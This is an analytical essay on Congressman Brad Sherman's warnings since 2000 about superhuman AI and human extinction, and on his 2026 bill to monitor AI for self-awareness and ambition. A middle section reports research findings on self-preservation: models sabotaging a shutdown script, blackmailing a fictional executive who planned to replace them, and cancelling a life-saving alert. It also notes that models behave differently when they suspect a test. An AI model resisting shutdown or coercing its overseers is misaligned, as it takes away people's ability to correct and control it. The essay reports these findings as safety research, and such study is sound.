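# Brad Sherman's warnings about AI and human survival since ChatGPT

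## Sherman's claim to have warned about AI for decades

Brad Sherman is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from Los Angeles. Since 2000 he has warned that scientists may create minds more capable than human ones, and that humanity may not survive the result. He calls his subject engineered intelligence, meaning intelligence beyond the human level created through computer or genetic engineering. He warned about both from the start, but has focused more on computer engineering since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2026 he introduced a bill on computer-engineered intelligence.

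Sherman has served in the House since 1997 and represents California's 32nd district, which includes the San Fernando Valley and much of the west side of Los Angeles. He sits on the Foreign Affairs and Financial Services committees, and has also served periodically on the Science Committee, where he made several of the statements below. He once chaired a Foreign Affairs subcommittee on nonproliferation, the effort to stop nuclear and biological weapons from spreading, and has looked to arms control ever since as a model for handling AI.

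Sherman is warning about what researchers call an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. A war that killed millions but left the survivors free to rebuild would not count. In the debate about AI, the feared cause is usually superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual tasks. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else is not superintelligent. The Turing test, which Sherman often brings up, requires much less than superintelligence. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950. A person trades typed messages with an unseen human and an unseen machine, and the machine passes if the person cannot tell which is which. Passing shows that a machine can imitate human conversation, but not whether it is smarter than people or dangerous to them.

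Sherman often points out how long he has been warning about AI. In *Issues of the Day* (2023), he told the House that he had first addressed the subject 23 years earlier. In June 2026 he gave the commencement address at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which his office published as *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026). There he quoted a forecast he had made in the same room in 2005 and jokingly called himself "the prophet that I obviously am". Dated documents exist for most of these early warnings, so his claim does not rest only on his memory.

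### The two speeches of 2000

The Congressional Record (2000) supports Sherman's claim about 2000. On the evening of 17 May 2000 he had an hour of House time, listed under the title *World Bank Should Not Consider Loans to Iran at This Time*. Near the end he raised a topic that he said had him stumped. His staff had advised him to leave it alone, because he would be the only one talking about it and would "look weird". He named three threats to humankind's continued existence that already got attention (nuclear proliferation, environmental catastrophe and overpopulation) and added engineered intelligence as a fourth. He said people might one day build machines considerably smarter than themselves, which might or might not regard people as their peers or masters. He also passed on a friend's remark that the last decision of the human race might be whether its successors are carbon-based or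 silicon-based, a line he used again at UCLA 26 years later.

Sherman proposed a national commission. He raised the idea again three weeks later, during an hour that had unexpectedly become available and for which he admitted he had prepared nothing (*Various Issues of the Day*, 2000). This time he wanted the commission to study the ethics of engineered intelligence. He explained that he did not know how to deal with these issues, and that Washington's tradition in such cases is to create a commission (Congressional Record, 2000).

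Sherman did warn Congress in 2000 about a threat to the human species, but he gave only a few sentences to machines that surpass their makers. Most of both speeches concerned genetic engineering, and much of that concerned rights, such as whether a dog with nearly human intelligence would deserve the protection of the Constitution, or whether a docile race made from animal DNA would be a race of slaves.

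Sherman was also not the first to raise the alarm in public, though he told the House that as far as he knew nobody had addressed the topic. In the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, and Sherman said in June 2000 that he had not had a chance to read it. He can fairly claim to have brought the argument to Congress very early, at some risk of ridicule.

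At a later meeting on supercomputing research, Sherman asked that some researchers work on keeping very intelligent computers free of self-awareness and ambition. Wonkette's *Brad Sherman*, a post on a political satire blog, ridiculed the request, saying that anyone who wanted robots without self-awareness, ambition or intelligence should get them elected to Congress.

### From the nanotechnology hearing to 2019

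In April 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), shows that Sherman asked each witness how many years it would take for any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence surpassing that of any known human. He told them to just shout out a number, and to make it a long one because Congress would forget the answer in less than a decade.

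Kurzweil, one of the four witnesses, said 26 years. Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, said 45. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, said he hoped it would never happen and wondered why public money should go towards a race of post-humans. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, said 25 to 30. She added that a picture of the world in 30 years might be wrong if it sounds like science fiction, but is definitely wrong if it doesn't. Sherman has repeated that remark, sometimes naming her, in nearly every statement on the subject since.

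Sherman also raised the issue in a bill to fund nanotechnology research. On 1 May 2003, the committee adopted his amendment adding the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence" to the bill's research on societal and ethical concerns. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) reports that at the same meeting the committee rejected his proposal to reserve 5 percent of the research budget for such questions. He and Chris Bell of Texas had taken the figure from the Human Genome Project, according to The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003). They did win an annual reporting requirement, and Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, credited them with it in the floor debate, according to the Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003).

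Sherman's request for money and reports seems to me too little to call a programme on AI safety, but he made it nearly twenty years before ChatGPT.

At the time, Sherman worried more about genetic engineers than computer engineers. He told The Hill that nobody knew whether computer engineers could make a machine that was "self-aware and ambitious", whereas genetic engineers started with material that already was.

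According to Sherman's own 2026 quotation of his 2005 UCLA address, he said computer engineers were "roughly three decades away" from a self-aware computer with intelligence far beyond that of humans. This fits what he was saying before and after the address.

His fullest statement from before ChatGPT is a keynote to a healthcare technology conference on 10 December 2007. The web version, *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence* (2007), has a note that he updated it in October 2013, and one footnote cites an article from spring 2008, so some of the text may be later than 2007. Even the 2013 update came nine years before ChatGPT. Sherman argued that people will use intelligent computers to design more intelligent ones, in a feedback loop. He rejected the view that a malevolent computer could do no harm because it sits in a box, saying that somebody would sell it hands in return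 for a good stock tip.

He took comfort in the idea that a machine might be intelligent, or even self-aware, without being ambitious. By ambition he meant a survival instinct and a desire to affect the world in order to survive and, usually, to spread. He contrasted his washing machine, which did not seem to care whether he turned it off, with his pet mouse, which did. He had therefore urged DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to make computers as useful as possible while avoiding self-awareness, or at least ambition. The 2026 bill has much the same goal.

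Sherman has also spoken of hearings he chaired on whether the rules against nuclear proliferation could serve as a model for controlling AI and genetic engineering, which he nearly always discusses together. In 2026 he said the hearings took place in 2008.

When he rejoined the House Science Committee in 2019 after a decade away, he submitted *Engineered Intelligence* (2019), a written statement that repeats the keynote almost word for word, including its reference to a mouse. His spoken remarks repeated less of it. According to the committee's transcript, *Members' Day Hearing* (2020), he asked that 1 or 2 percent of the effort spent on making computers smarter go to preventing self-awareness, ambition and autonomy. He also wanted a ban on raising the intelligence of any life form, saying that he accepted fatter cows but did not want to eat a smarter one.

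### His forecasts

Sherman has been much less consistent about timing. His office's page on the 2026 bill, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, gives the latest estimate, that AI will surpass human intelligence within a few years, and attributes it to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and others.

| When | Forecast | Year implied |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | Sherman: perhaps not for decades, but within the lifetime of younger people in the chamber | None |
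| April 2003 | Kurzweil: 26 years | 2029 |
| April 2003 | Colvin: 45 years | 2048 |
| April 2003 | Peterson: 25 to 30 years | 2028 to 2033 |
| June 2005 | Sherman: roughly three decades | About 2035 |
| December 2007 | Sherman, citing the 2003 witnesses: roughly 25 years | About 2028 |
| May 2019 | Sherman, aloud: perhaps 30 or 35 years from 2003 | 2033 to 2038 |
| April 2023 | Sherman: the second half of this century | After 2050 |
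| 2026 | Altman and others, cited by Sherman's office: within a few years | About 2030 |

The experts at the 2003 hearing did not reach the consensus Sherman described in the 2007 entry, that a computer would pass the Turing test and exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years. Two of the four witnesses gave figures near 25 years, Colvin's was nearly twice that, and Winner declined to give one. Sherman's question had not mentioned the Turing test either. He repeated the claim in his written statement of 2019, on the same day that he told the committee aloud that the experts might have been "a little premature".

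In 2005 Sherman expected a self-aware, superhuman computer by about 2035. In 2023 he pushed that date back by at least 15 years, even though ChatGPT had appeared five months earlier. Two professors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had just briefed the House, and Sherman concluded from the briefing that AI had clearly met the Turing test. But he said computers were cheating by drawing on the whole internet to mimic a human's reply, like a parrot. He thought real intelligence was probably still decades off and that the world would need a new test.

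He had a point about the test, which has always measured imitation. But passing it was half of the forecast in the 2007 keynote, and by his own account that half had come true about five years early. He did not treat this as a reason to expect the other half sooner. At UCLA in 2026, he quoted the 2005 forecast but left out the 2023 one.

Altman's prediction, which Sherman's office now cites in support of the bill, also conflicts with the date Sherman gave the House in 2023. If AI surpasses human intelligence within a few years, that will happen before 2035 and some two decades before the second half of the century begins. Altman runs a company that sells AI, and his forecast does not prove that this will happen.

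The 2005 forecast was also about self-awareness, and Sherman did not say in 2026 that computers had achieved it. He told the graduates that the most powerful computers yet built don't seem to care if you unplug them.

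## The argument that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons

On 28 April 2023, Sherman spent the first part of a half-hour House speech on AI. Two days earlier, Speaker Kevin McCarthy had brought the whole House together to hear the MIT professors Antonio Torralba and Aleksander Madry, whose briefing convinced Sherman that AI had passed the Turing test. Sherman commended McCarthy for this, which he said he didn't do often. The speech contains most of the arguments he has used since. He began with ChatGPT, which he thought people could manage, then turned to a later kind of AI that he thought might replace them.

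### From tool to creature

In the speech, Sherman classed the AI of 2023 as a tool, like writing, fire, jet travel and the internet. He expected bad people to use it for bad ends, and he expected it to invade privacy and wrongly deny people loans. But he said that society had faced such problems for a hundred years and would be able to deal with these too.

He was more careful about the second half of the century. He started to say that it "will see" an intelligent AI with further properties, then corrected himself to "might very well see". He said the AI may be self-aware, meaning it knows it exists on a planet it can affect, and may have volition, or will. It may also have ambition, in the sense he gave the word in his 2007 keynote. Only the consequence came without a "may". He said a self-aware and ambitious AI "will have risks that are beyond the apocalypse to the human race".

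In 2026 the Office of Congressman Brad Sherman used its page on his bill to distinguish AI as a tool in human hands from this later kind of AI, which it called a "creature" with objectives of its own. The office said that the bill is about the creature.

Sherman argues that a creature of this kind would be so dangerous because intelligence is the most powerful thing on the planet. He told the House that it had given people fire, nuclear fusion and an unending supply of cat videos. He said a new level of intelligence last arose when our ancestors met a Neanderthal, and that it went badly for the Neanderthal. He has used the Neanderthal comparison in almost every statement since 2007.

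The comparison with Neanderthals does not fully support Sherman's argument. Scientists still disagree about why the Neanderthals died out some 40,000 years ago. Small, scattered populations and a changing climate may have mattered as much as competition with modern humans, and it is not clear that Neanderthals were less intelligent. They also interbred with modern humans, and most people outside Africa still carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

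Even if superior intelligence did wipe them out, both groups were already creatures in Sherman's sense. They wanted the same food and shelter, and evolution had given both a drive to survive. Their meeting may show what happens when a more capable creature arrives, but it gives no reason to think a machine will become one. Sherman's 2023 speech was fairly hopeful on that question.

### Computers, cockroaches and DNA

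He gave the House two reasons for hope. One was that people are designing the AI and may understand what they are doing. The other was that computers, in our experience, have no will or ambition. He said that if you tell the largest computer you plan to unplug it and sell it for parts, it will help you calculate what the parts are worth, whereas a cockroach is not okay with being unplugged.

Sherman's reference to a cockroach comes from his argument about genetic engineering, which he thought might matter more than ChatGPT. He argued that DNA that did not lead living things to survive and reproduce is no longer around, so genetic engineers, unlike computer engineers, start with material that already has a survival instinct.

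His usual example is a huge mammal, made from human DNA, that will score higher than your kids on the law school admission test. In his updated version of his 2007 keynote, the animal weighed 2,000 pounds and had a 300-pound brain. In 2023 he described a 1,000-pound animal with a 100-pound brain, and in 2026 he put the brain at 90 pounds. A heavy brain would not be enough to make an animal that intelligent, since a sperm whale's brain weighs about 17 pounds, more than five times as much as a human's. But his point about the survival instinct doesn't depend on the animal's size.

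Sherman expects genetic engineers to produce something beyond the human through steps that are hard to oppose, first curing diseases and disabilities and then enhancing healthy people. In 2023 he proposed allowing genetic engineering that prevents intellectual disability but banning its use to create intelligence beyond that of the average human.

Sherman told graduates at UCLA in June 2026 that even if people fail to control AI, "we may luck out". According to the text from his office, he compared AI to a mind that does not care whether it continues to exist, which he called a gross oversimplification of Zen Buddhism. He said AI might not care about anything and might remain a tool, but that the product of genetic engineering "will be a creature".

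### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sherman has compared engineered intelligence with nuclear weapons or nuclear powers several times, and has not always meant the same thing.

| When | His words | What he was comparing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007, updated October 2013 | "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons" | Engineered intelligence, whether from computers or genes, with nuclear proliferation |
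| May 2019 | The same words, in Sherman's written statement | The same |
| April 2023 | "beyond the apocalypse" | The risks of a self-aware, ambitious AI with an apocalypse of no stated kind |
| 2026, bill page | "may be even more dangerous" | An AI system with the Chinese and the Russians |
| June 2026 | "until now, the most dangerous technology was nuclear" | Nuclear technology with AI and genetic engineering |

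The 2007 sentence, which may date from the 2013 update, is milder than it sounds. Sherman presents it as his opinion ("I think"), and it concerns an "issue" rather than a weapon and covers genetic engineering as well as AI. The 2023 phrase is more dramatic, but it applies only if AI becomes self-aware and ambitious, and he did not mention nuclear weapons in that part of the speech. He made his strongest claim at UCLA, where "until now" implies that AI or genetic engineering is already the more dangerous technology, although he had just told the same audience that AI might never become a creature.

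In the 2007 keynote, Sherman also said how he expected the history of engineered intelligence to differ from that of nuclear technology. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 that a nuclear weapon was possible, and six years later the United States used one. The public saw the harm first, and nuclear power and nuclear medicine came afterwards. Sherman expected engineered intelligence to bring undeniable benefits long before any serious danger. He said its introduction would be "gradual, not explosive", although he had just called it more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. He was glad of the extra time but feared that people would waste it.

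Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, drew a similar lesson from an earlier episode when he testified to the Senate three months after Sherman's 2023 speech. Russell (2023) recalled in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* that in September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper the next morning, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that it is far better to prepare too early than too late.

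Sherman has not estimated how many people either technology might kill, or how likely that is. The best argument for his comparison comes from his own distinction between tools and creatures. A nuclear warhead is a tool that does nothing until people decide to use it, and those people usually want to live, which is why threats of retaliation can deter them. An AI creature more intelligent than people would make its own decisions, and could change its plans when people tried to stop it. It also would not need weapons of its own. Russell pointed out that AI systems can already send email, hire people, and buy goods and services online, including DNA synthesis.

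There is also a strong argument that nuclear weapons are more dangerous. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads that are known to work, while nobody has built the creature that Sherman describes, and he says that nobody may ever do so. At UCLA he noted that the world had gone 80 years without a nuclear war. That is some evidence that people can manage a very dangerous technology, though 80 years is not long and luck may have played a part. But engineers understand nuclear technology much better than AI. Russell said that if today's methods of making AI safe were reactors, they would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". He said that regulators can require a standard nuclear power plant design with reasonably guaranteed safety, but that no such template exists for AI.

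Sherman can therefore reasonably say that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons if something like his creature is possible, but he has not shown that AI is already more dangerous.

### Danger without self-awareness

Many researchers who share Sherman's fear think an AI could be dangerous without being self-aware or having a survival instinct. Russell's argument starts from his field's long-standing definition of intelligence, which is that a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply those objectives and can get them wrong. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king in the Greek myth who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

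A weak system with the wrong objective does limited damage. Russell told the Senate that a more intelligent one can act to prevent human interference, acquire more resources and deceive people about its intentions, because doing so helps it achieve the objective. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. Even if the robot doesn't fear death or value its own existence, it has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. In such a case, researchers call staying switched on an instrumental goal, meaning one that a system pursues only because it helps with another.

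Sherman often cites *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. At UCLA he said that, according to the book, an AI that becomes self-aware and self-directed will find humanity "annoying and threatening" and dispatch it rather quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue that a superintelligence might see people as a threat, because people could build a rival to it. But they don't rest their case on self-awareness, and the AI they describe could kill people without being annoyed by them. It could simply use up what people need to live, as builders destroy an anthill without disliking ants.

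If these researchers are right, Sherman's warning becomes stronger and his reassurance weaker. An AI that didn't care whether it existed would still resist being switched off if it cared about finishing a task, so a tool could threaten people without first becoming a creature. The AI would be safe in the way he hopes only if it cared about nothing at all, as he also suggested at UCLA, but companies are working hard to build AI systems that pursue tasks.

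Russell's testimony also weakens the contrast with DNA. Companies train large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to imitate human writing. People write to persuade, to sell or to win someone's love, and Russell thinks a model may pick up such goals by imitating them. He mentioned a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that told the journalist Kevin Roose at great length that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Sherman is right that silicon has no survival instinct, but the text used to train these models is full of people trying to stay alive. It is not known whether the models acquire the instinct or only the language that expresses it.

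Sherman hoped that people may understand what they are designing, but Russell said that they largely don't. Training makes quintillions or more small adjustments to a network, and how the finished system works inside remains a mystery. Russell's group found that an average player using an unusual but legal style could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human.

Sherman's legislative proposals have moved closer to Russell's view than his speeches have. Four days after the UCLA address, Sherman (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed extending a legal definition to cover AI processes that may show any of several warning signs. One is "self-preservation as an instrumental strategy, or shutdown avoidance", which Russell's coffee robot would show. The signs of ambition include hacking and deception, neither of which requires a survival instinct. Self-awareness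 includes a system's ability to keep and use an internal model of itself over time, which it might do without any inner experience.

### Do AI systems accept being unplugged?

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested something very close to Sherman's claim in 2025. Its researchers gave AI models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The model could edit the script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

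Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that this was self-preservation. They thought the models might be confused, since they had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and in o3. Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), reported that some models still interfered even when explicitly told not to, in up to 97 percent of runs.

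The experiments do not show that any of these models wanted to live, but they do show that a model can disable its off switch to finish some maths problems. If Rajamanoharan and Nanda are right, clearer instructions can fix much of the problem, at least when the task is simple and somebody has anticipated the conflict.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several companies by giving them control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

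The researchers had designed the story to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, and said they knew of no such case in real use. The models also may not have taken the story seriously. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it said it was being tested. Some of the behaviour may therefore disappear when a model suspects a test, which makes the results harder to interpret in either direction.

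The same study is probably the source of the most alarming sentence on Sherman's bill page. Citing the journal *Nature*, his office writes that some AI models have proved capable of cheating, "deliberate deception" and even planning a murder to achieve "a single goal". The page gives no title or date, but the description closely matches "AI models that lie, cheat and plot murder: how dangerous are LLMs really?", which is a news feature by the journalist Matthew Hutson rather than a research paper. *Nature* published it in October 2025. It begins with another of Anthropic's scenarios, in which the executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

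The summary on the bill page accurately describes what the models did, but it leaves out that the victim was fictional and the situation contrived. Hutson also reported that some researchers regard such behaviour as a serious threat while others call it hype, so calling it "deliberate" means taking a side in an open dispute. A "single goal" was not always the cause either. In the blackmail tests, some models acted against the executive when he threatened to replace them, even though his plans did not conflict with their assigned goal.

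The bill page also conflicts with what Sherman said at UCLA. It cites tests in which AI models acted against people who planned to replace them, but he told the graduates that the most powerful computers don't seem to care if you unplug them. Some of the models tested in 2025 resisted shutdown when they had a task to finish and a way to prevent it, although a chatbot with nothing at stake may well help you price its parts, as Sherman said in 2023.

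## His response to the extinction warnings of researchers and company leaders

In 2000 Sherman's staff told him that he would be the only one talking about engineered intelligence. By the spring of 2023 plenty of others were talking about it, including many of the people who had developed modern AI or ran the companies selling it.

In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the pause letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop on their own. The signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the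 neural networks behind today's AI. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

All three did sign the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. The statement contained no call for anyone to stop anything, which probably helps explain why the company leaders were willing to sign.

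Sherman has responded to the pause letter several times, but does not seem to have responded directly to the extinction statement. His House speech came a month before the statement, and in 2026 his UCLA address and the page on his bill mentioned only the letter. This is a little surprising, because the statement is closer to his own argument. Unlike the letter, it mentions extinction and compares the risk from AI to nuclear war.

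### Why he expected no pause

Sherman answered the letter in his April 2023 speech. He took the danger at least as seriously as the signatories did, but told the House that "we will not see a 6-month delay". He said China would not stop developing AI, and American corporations wouldn't either, because they saw big profits. He added that a delay wouldn't accomplish much anyway, because the issues were "intractable" and the country had already squandered at least 23 years failing to deal with them.

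Sherman was right that there would be no pause. Altman said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but that it was still building on GPT-4. Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter he signed, a good illustration of Sherman's point about profits. In the 2026 address, published by his office, Sherman joked that the pause "lasted six minutes". He told the graduates that anyone who understood money and power would know that another attempt was unlikely to succeed.

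His claim that six months would achieve little is harder to assess. If "intractable" means that the problems have no solution, the research he asked for later in the same speech would not help either. He more likely meant that six months is very short for such a hard problem, which is reasonable. But the letter asked for *at least* six months, and the fact that 23 years were wasted is not a reason to forgo another six months.

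Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agreed with Sherman that six months was too short. He explained in *Time* magazine that he had not signed the letter because it asked for too little, and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems. Sherman, by contrast, gave up on the idea of a halt.

The letter partly anticipated the objection about China. It said that the pause should be verifiable and include all the key actors, so it was not asking American companies to stop alone. It also pointed out that society had held back from other technologies, such as human cloning and heritable changes to human genes. Sherman himself wants limits on genetic engineering, which a rival country could also ignore. The cases are not quite alike, since human cloning never attracted the trillions of dollars being spent on AI. Still, he needs a reason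 to think that countries can agree to limit genetic engineering but not to pause AI.

By 2026 he was talking about China differently. In 2023 he had said himself that China would not stop. At UCLA he said "we will be told" that if we don't do it, China will, which makes it sound like other people's excuse. He then urged the graduates to ask how to work with all nations rather than how to beat China. But his bill page, from about the same time, still says that no future pause is likely. An international agreement strong enough to control AI would presumably require some work to stop, and he has not explained why governments would accept that if they would not accept a pause. He may have in mind an agreement that allows AI tools and forbids only the creature, in which case most companies could carry on as before.

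Sherman has also made the letter sound more like his own argument than it was. At UCLA he said it had described AI as an existential threat to all humankind, and on the bill page his office describes the letter's subject as the risk of self-aware AI. The letter never mentions self-awareness, and it also covers propaganda and lost jobs. One of its questions is whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace them, which is close to what Sherman has been asking since 2000. But the proposed pause applied only to the largest training runs and explicitly not to AI development in general, whereas Sherman speaks of a break in AI research.

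### The book he held up in Congress

Sherman held up a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a congressional hearing and recommended it, sometime between the book's release in September 2025 and mid-January 2026. According to a rough transcript that a viewer posted online, he said the AI companies were not really focused on the issue the book raises, and that "the title tells it all".

The viewer did not say which hearing it was. It may have been the House Financial Services Committee's *From Principles to Policy* (2025), held on 10 December, where the witnesses included executives from Google Cloud, Nasdaq and the property website Zillow. The committee wanted to know how banks and housing companies use AI and whether existing laws hold them back. Another possibility is the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), held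 on 14 January, with two former deputy national security advisers and an economist as witnesses. If it was either of these, Sherman raised human extinction at a hearing whose announced subject was something else.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using methods at all like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They note that engineers train AI systems without directly choosing what those systems will end up wanting. They compare this with evolution, which favoured humans who had many surviving children but produced people who like sweet food and sex, and who invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. In the same way, they argue, a superintelligence would end up with strange goals that its makers never intended, and people would lose any fight with it over resources. They add that engineers could not learn from the first serious failure,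 as they usually do, because it would kill everyone.

Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected in her review that this last step depends on AI advancing suddenly from a level that people can manage to one that they can't, and that the book does little to show that it will. If AI improves gradually, engineers will see systems go wrong while they are still too weak to do much harm, and will have many chances to correct their methods. Yudkowsky and Soares think such lessons may not carry over to stronger systems, because a weak system can't take over the world and so nobody can observe what it would do if it could. This is a real difficulty and a reason to doubt that people will succeed, but the title says that they will fail. Collier's objection weakens the book's certainty more than its claim that the danger is serious.

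Sherman's argument doesn't depend on the book's certainty. At UCLA he presented its conclusion as something its authors "argue" and "believe". His hope that people might "luck out" is also hard to reconcile with the book's title, which leaves very little room for luck. He has been less careful elsewhere, as his bill page says that the risk "is summarized by the title", and he reportedly said something similar at the hearing.

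Sherman also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what to do. They want a worldwide halt, with international monitoring of even quite small collections of advanced chips. Sherman recommends their book but regards its main demand as politically hopeless, and his bill proposes a research programme instead. Soares still advised him on the bill.

### Surprise among people who work on AI risk

News of the hearing soon reached an online forum popular with people who work on AI risk. The person who reported it saw the hearing as a clear success for the book, since someone in power could now hold up a copy and point to it. Others were more struck that Sherman had said much the same thing in 2007. One participant asked how he could have been in Congress the whole time without their hearing about him.

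Another called this a major oversight, saying that people worried about AI had mostly ruled out political advocacy, so nobody was making the contacts in Congress that would have led them to Sherman. A third thought the bigger problem was that so few people had worked seriously on AI risk for most of the past two decades that they would have missed most opportunities whatever their strategy. One participant, however, knew of several organisations that had been in contact with Sherman's office in recent years.

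Sherman's early statements had always been public, but a small community that wanted to discuss little besides the risk of human extinction from AI was not looking for such statements in Congress.

One reply in the discussion just referred readers to Senator James Inhofe in 2015, the year he threw a snowball on the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming. The point was presumably that members of Congress use all sorts of props, and that a prop does not show that the argument behind it is sound or that it persuaded anyone else.

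Sherman's gesture also prompted a survey of Congress in January 2026. Its maker spent a few hundred dollars to have Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, search the web for every member's public statements about AI. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans). It also scored their worry about existential risk and their focus on competition with China. The survey put Sherman among the roughly 20 members who took such AI seriously, and in the smaller group who were also concerned about safety.

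About a third of the 20 or so members were worried mainly about losing a race with China. Sherman is an accountant and tax lawyer, while three of the members most concerned about safety had some technical background: Bill Foster of Illinois is a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu of California has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer of Virginia was studying for a master's in machine learning.

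The survey is a rough guide at best. It found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members, who may have views they have not expressed in public. Its maker checked many of the quotations and some of the scores, found at least one small mistake, and warned that the scores were noisy. For Sherman, the survey used the Neanderthal comparison from his 2007 speech, which does not show what he thought of the models of 2026. It probably put him in the right group anyway, since within months he had introduced a bill on the subject.

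### The warnings of 2026

A new round of warnings came from inside Anthropic in September 2026. Solender (2026) reported in the Axios article *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that the researcher Jacob Coxon had quit the company after four months, giving up his shares. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed, and one of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction could happen "in the next few years".

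Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Lieu promoted a bill that would require AI developers to build in a kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced one to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Solender does not mention Sherman, who had introduced his own bill before the warnings. Sherman does not appear to have responded to them directly.

In 2026 Sherman came closest to responding to company leaders on his bill page. There he cites Altman's forecast of superhuman AI as a reason to act, but he also accuses the industry of "spending a lot of money to convince us that AI is benign", and the two points don't fit together well. The accusation has some basis. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped to launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation of AI. But the heads of three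 leading companies had signed a warning about extinction in 2023, and by September 2026 Anthropic employees were telling the public that AI could kill all humans. Some critics of the industry complain instead that it exaggerates the danger to make its products seem powerful.

The reaction in Congress was mixed. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Sherman's staff had feared much the same in 2000. Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and the House was scheduled to meet for only four more days before the November elections. Many Democrats talked about addressing it in 2027.

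## His proposal to monitor AI for self-awareness and ambition

Sherman does not expect anyone to stop building AI, so his remedy has to work while companies keep building it. It began as his request to DARPA about design. In the 2007 keynote, he was confident that with planning, people could have the benefits of supercomputers without creating a new level of intelligence. They could "then pause and decide" whether they wanted a new intelligent species or two.

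In April 2023, Sherman told the House that 10 percent of the money "we spend" on AI research should go to preventing self-awareness, volition and ambition, and to monitoring for them. He added that perhaps someone should also monitor whether AI knew it was being watched. He didn't expect companies to pay for this, because they would try to make AI profitable rather than trustworthy. That is partly right. A company loses customers if its product ignores instructions, so it has good reason to fix the failures that customers see. It has much less reason to pay for research on a disaster that may never happen and that would hurt everyone, not just its customers.

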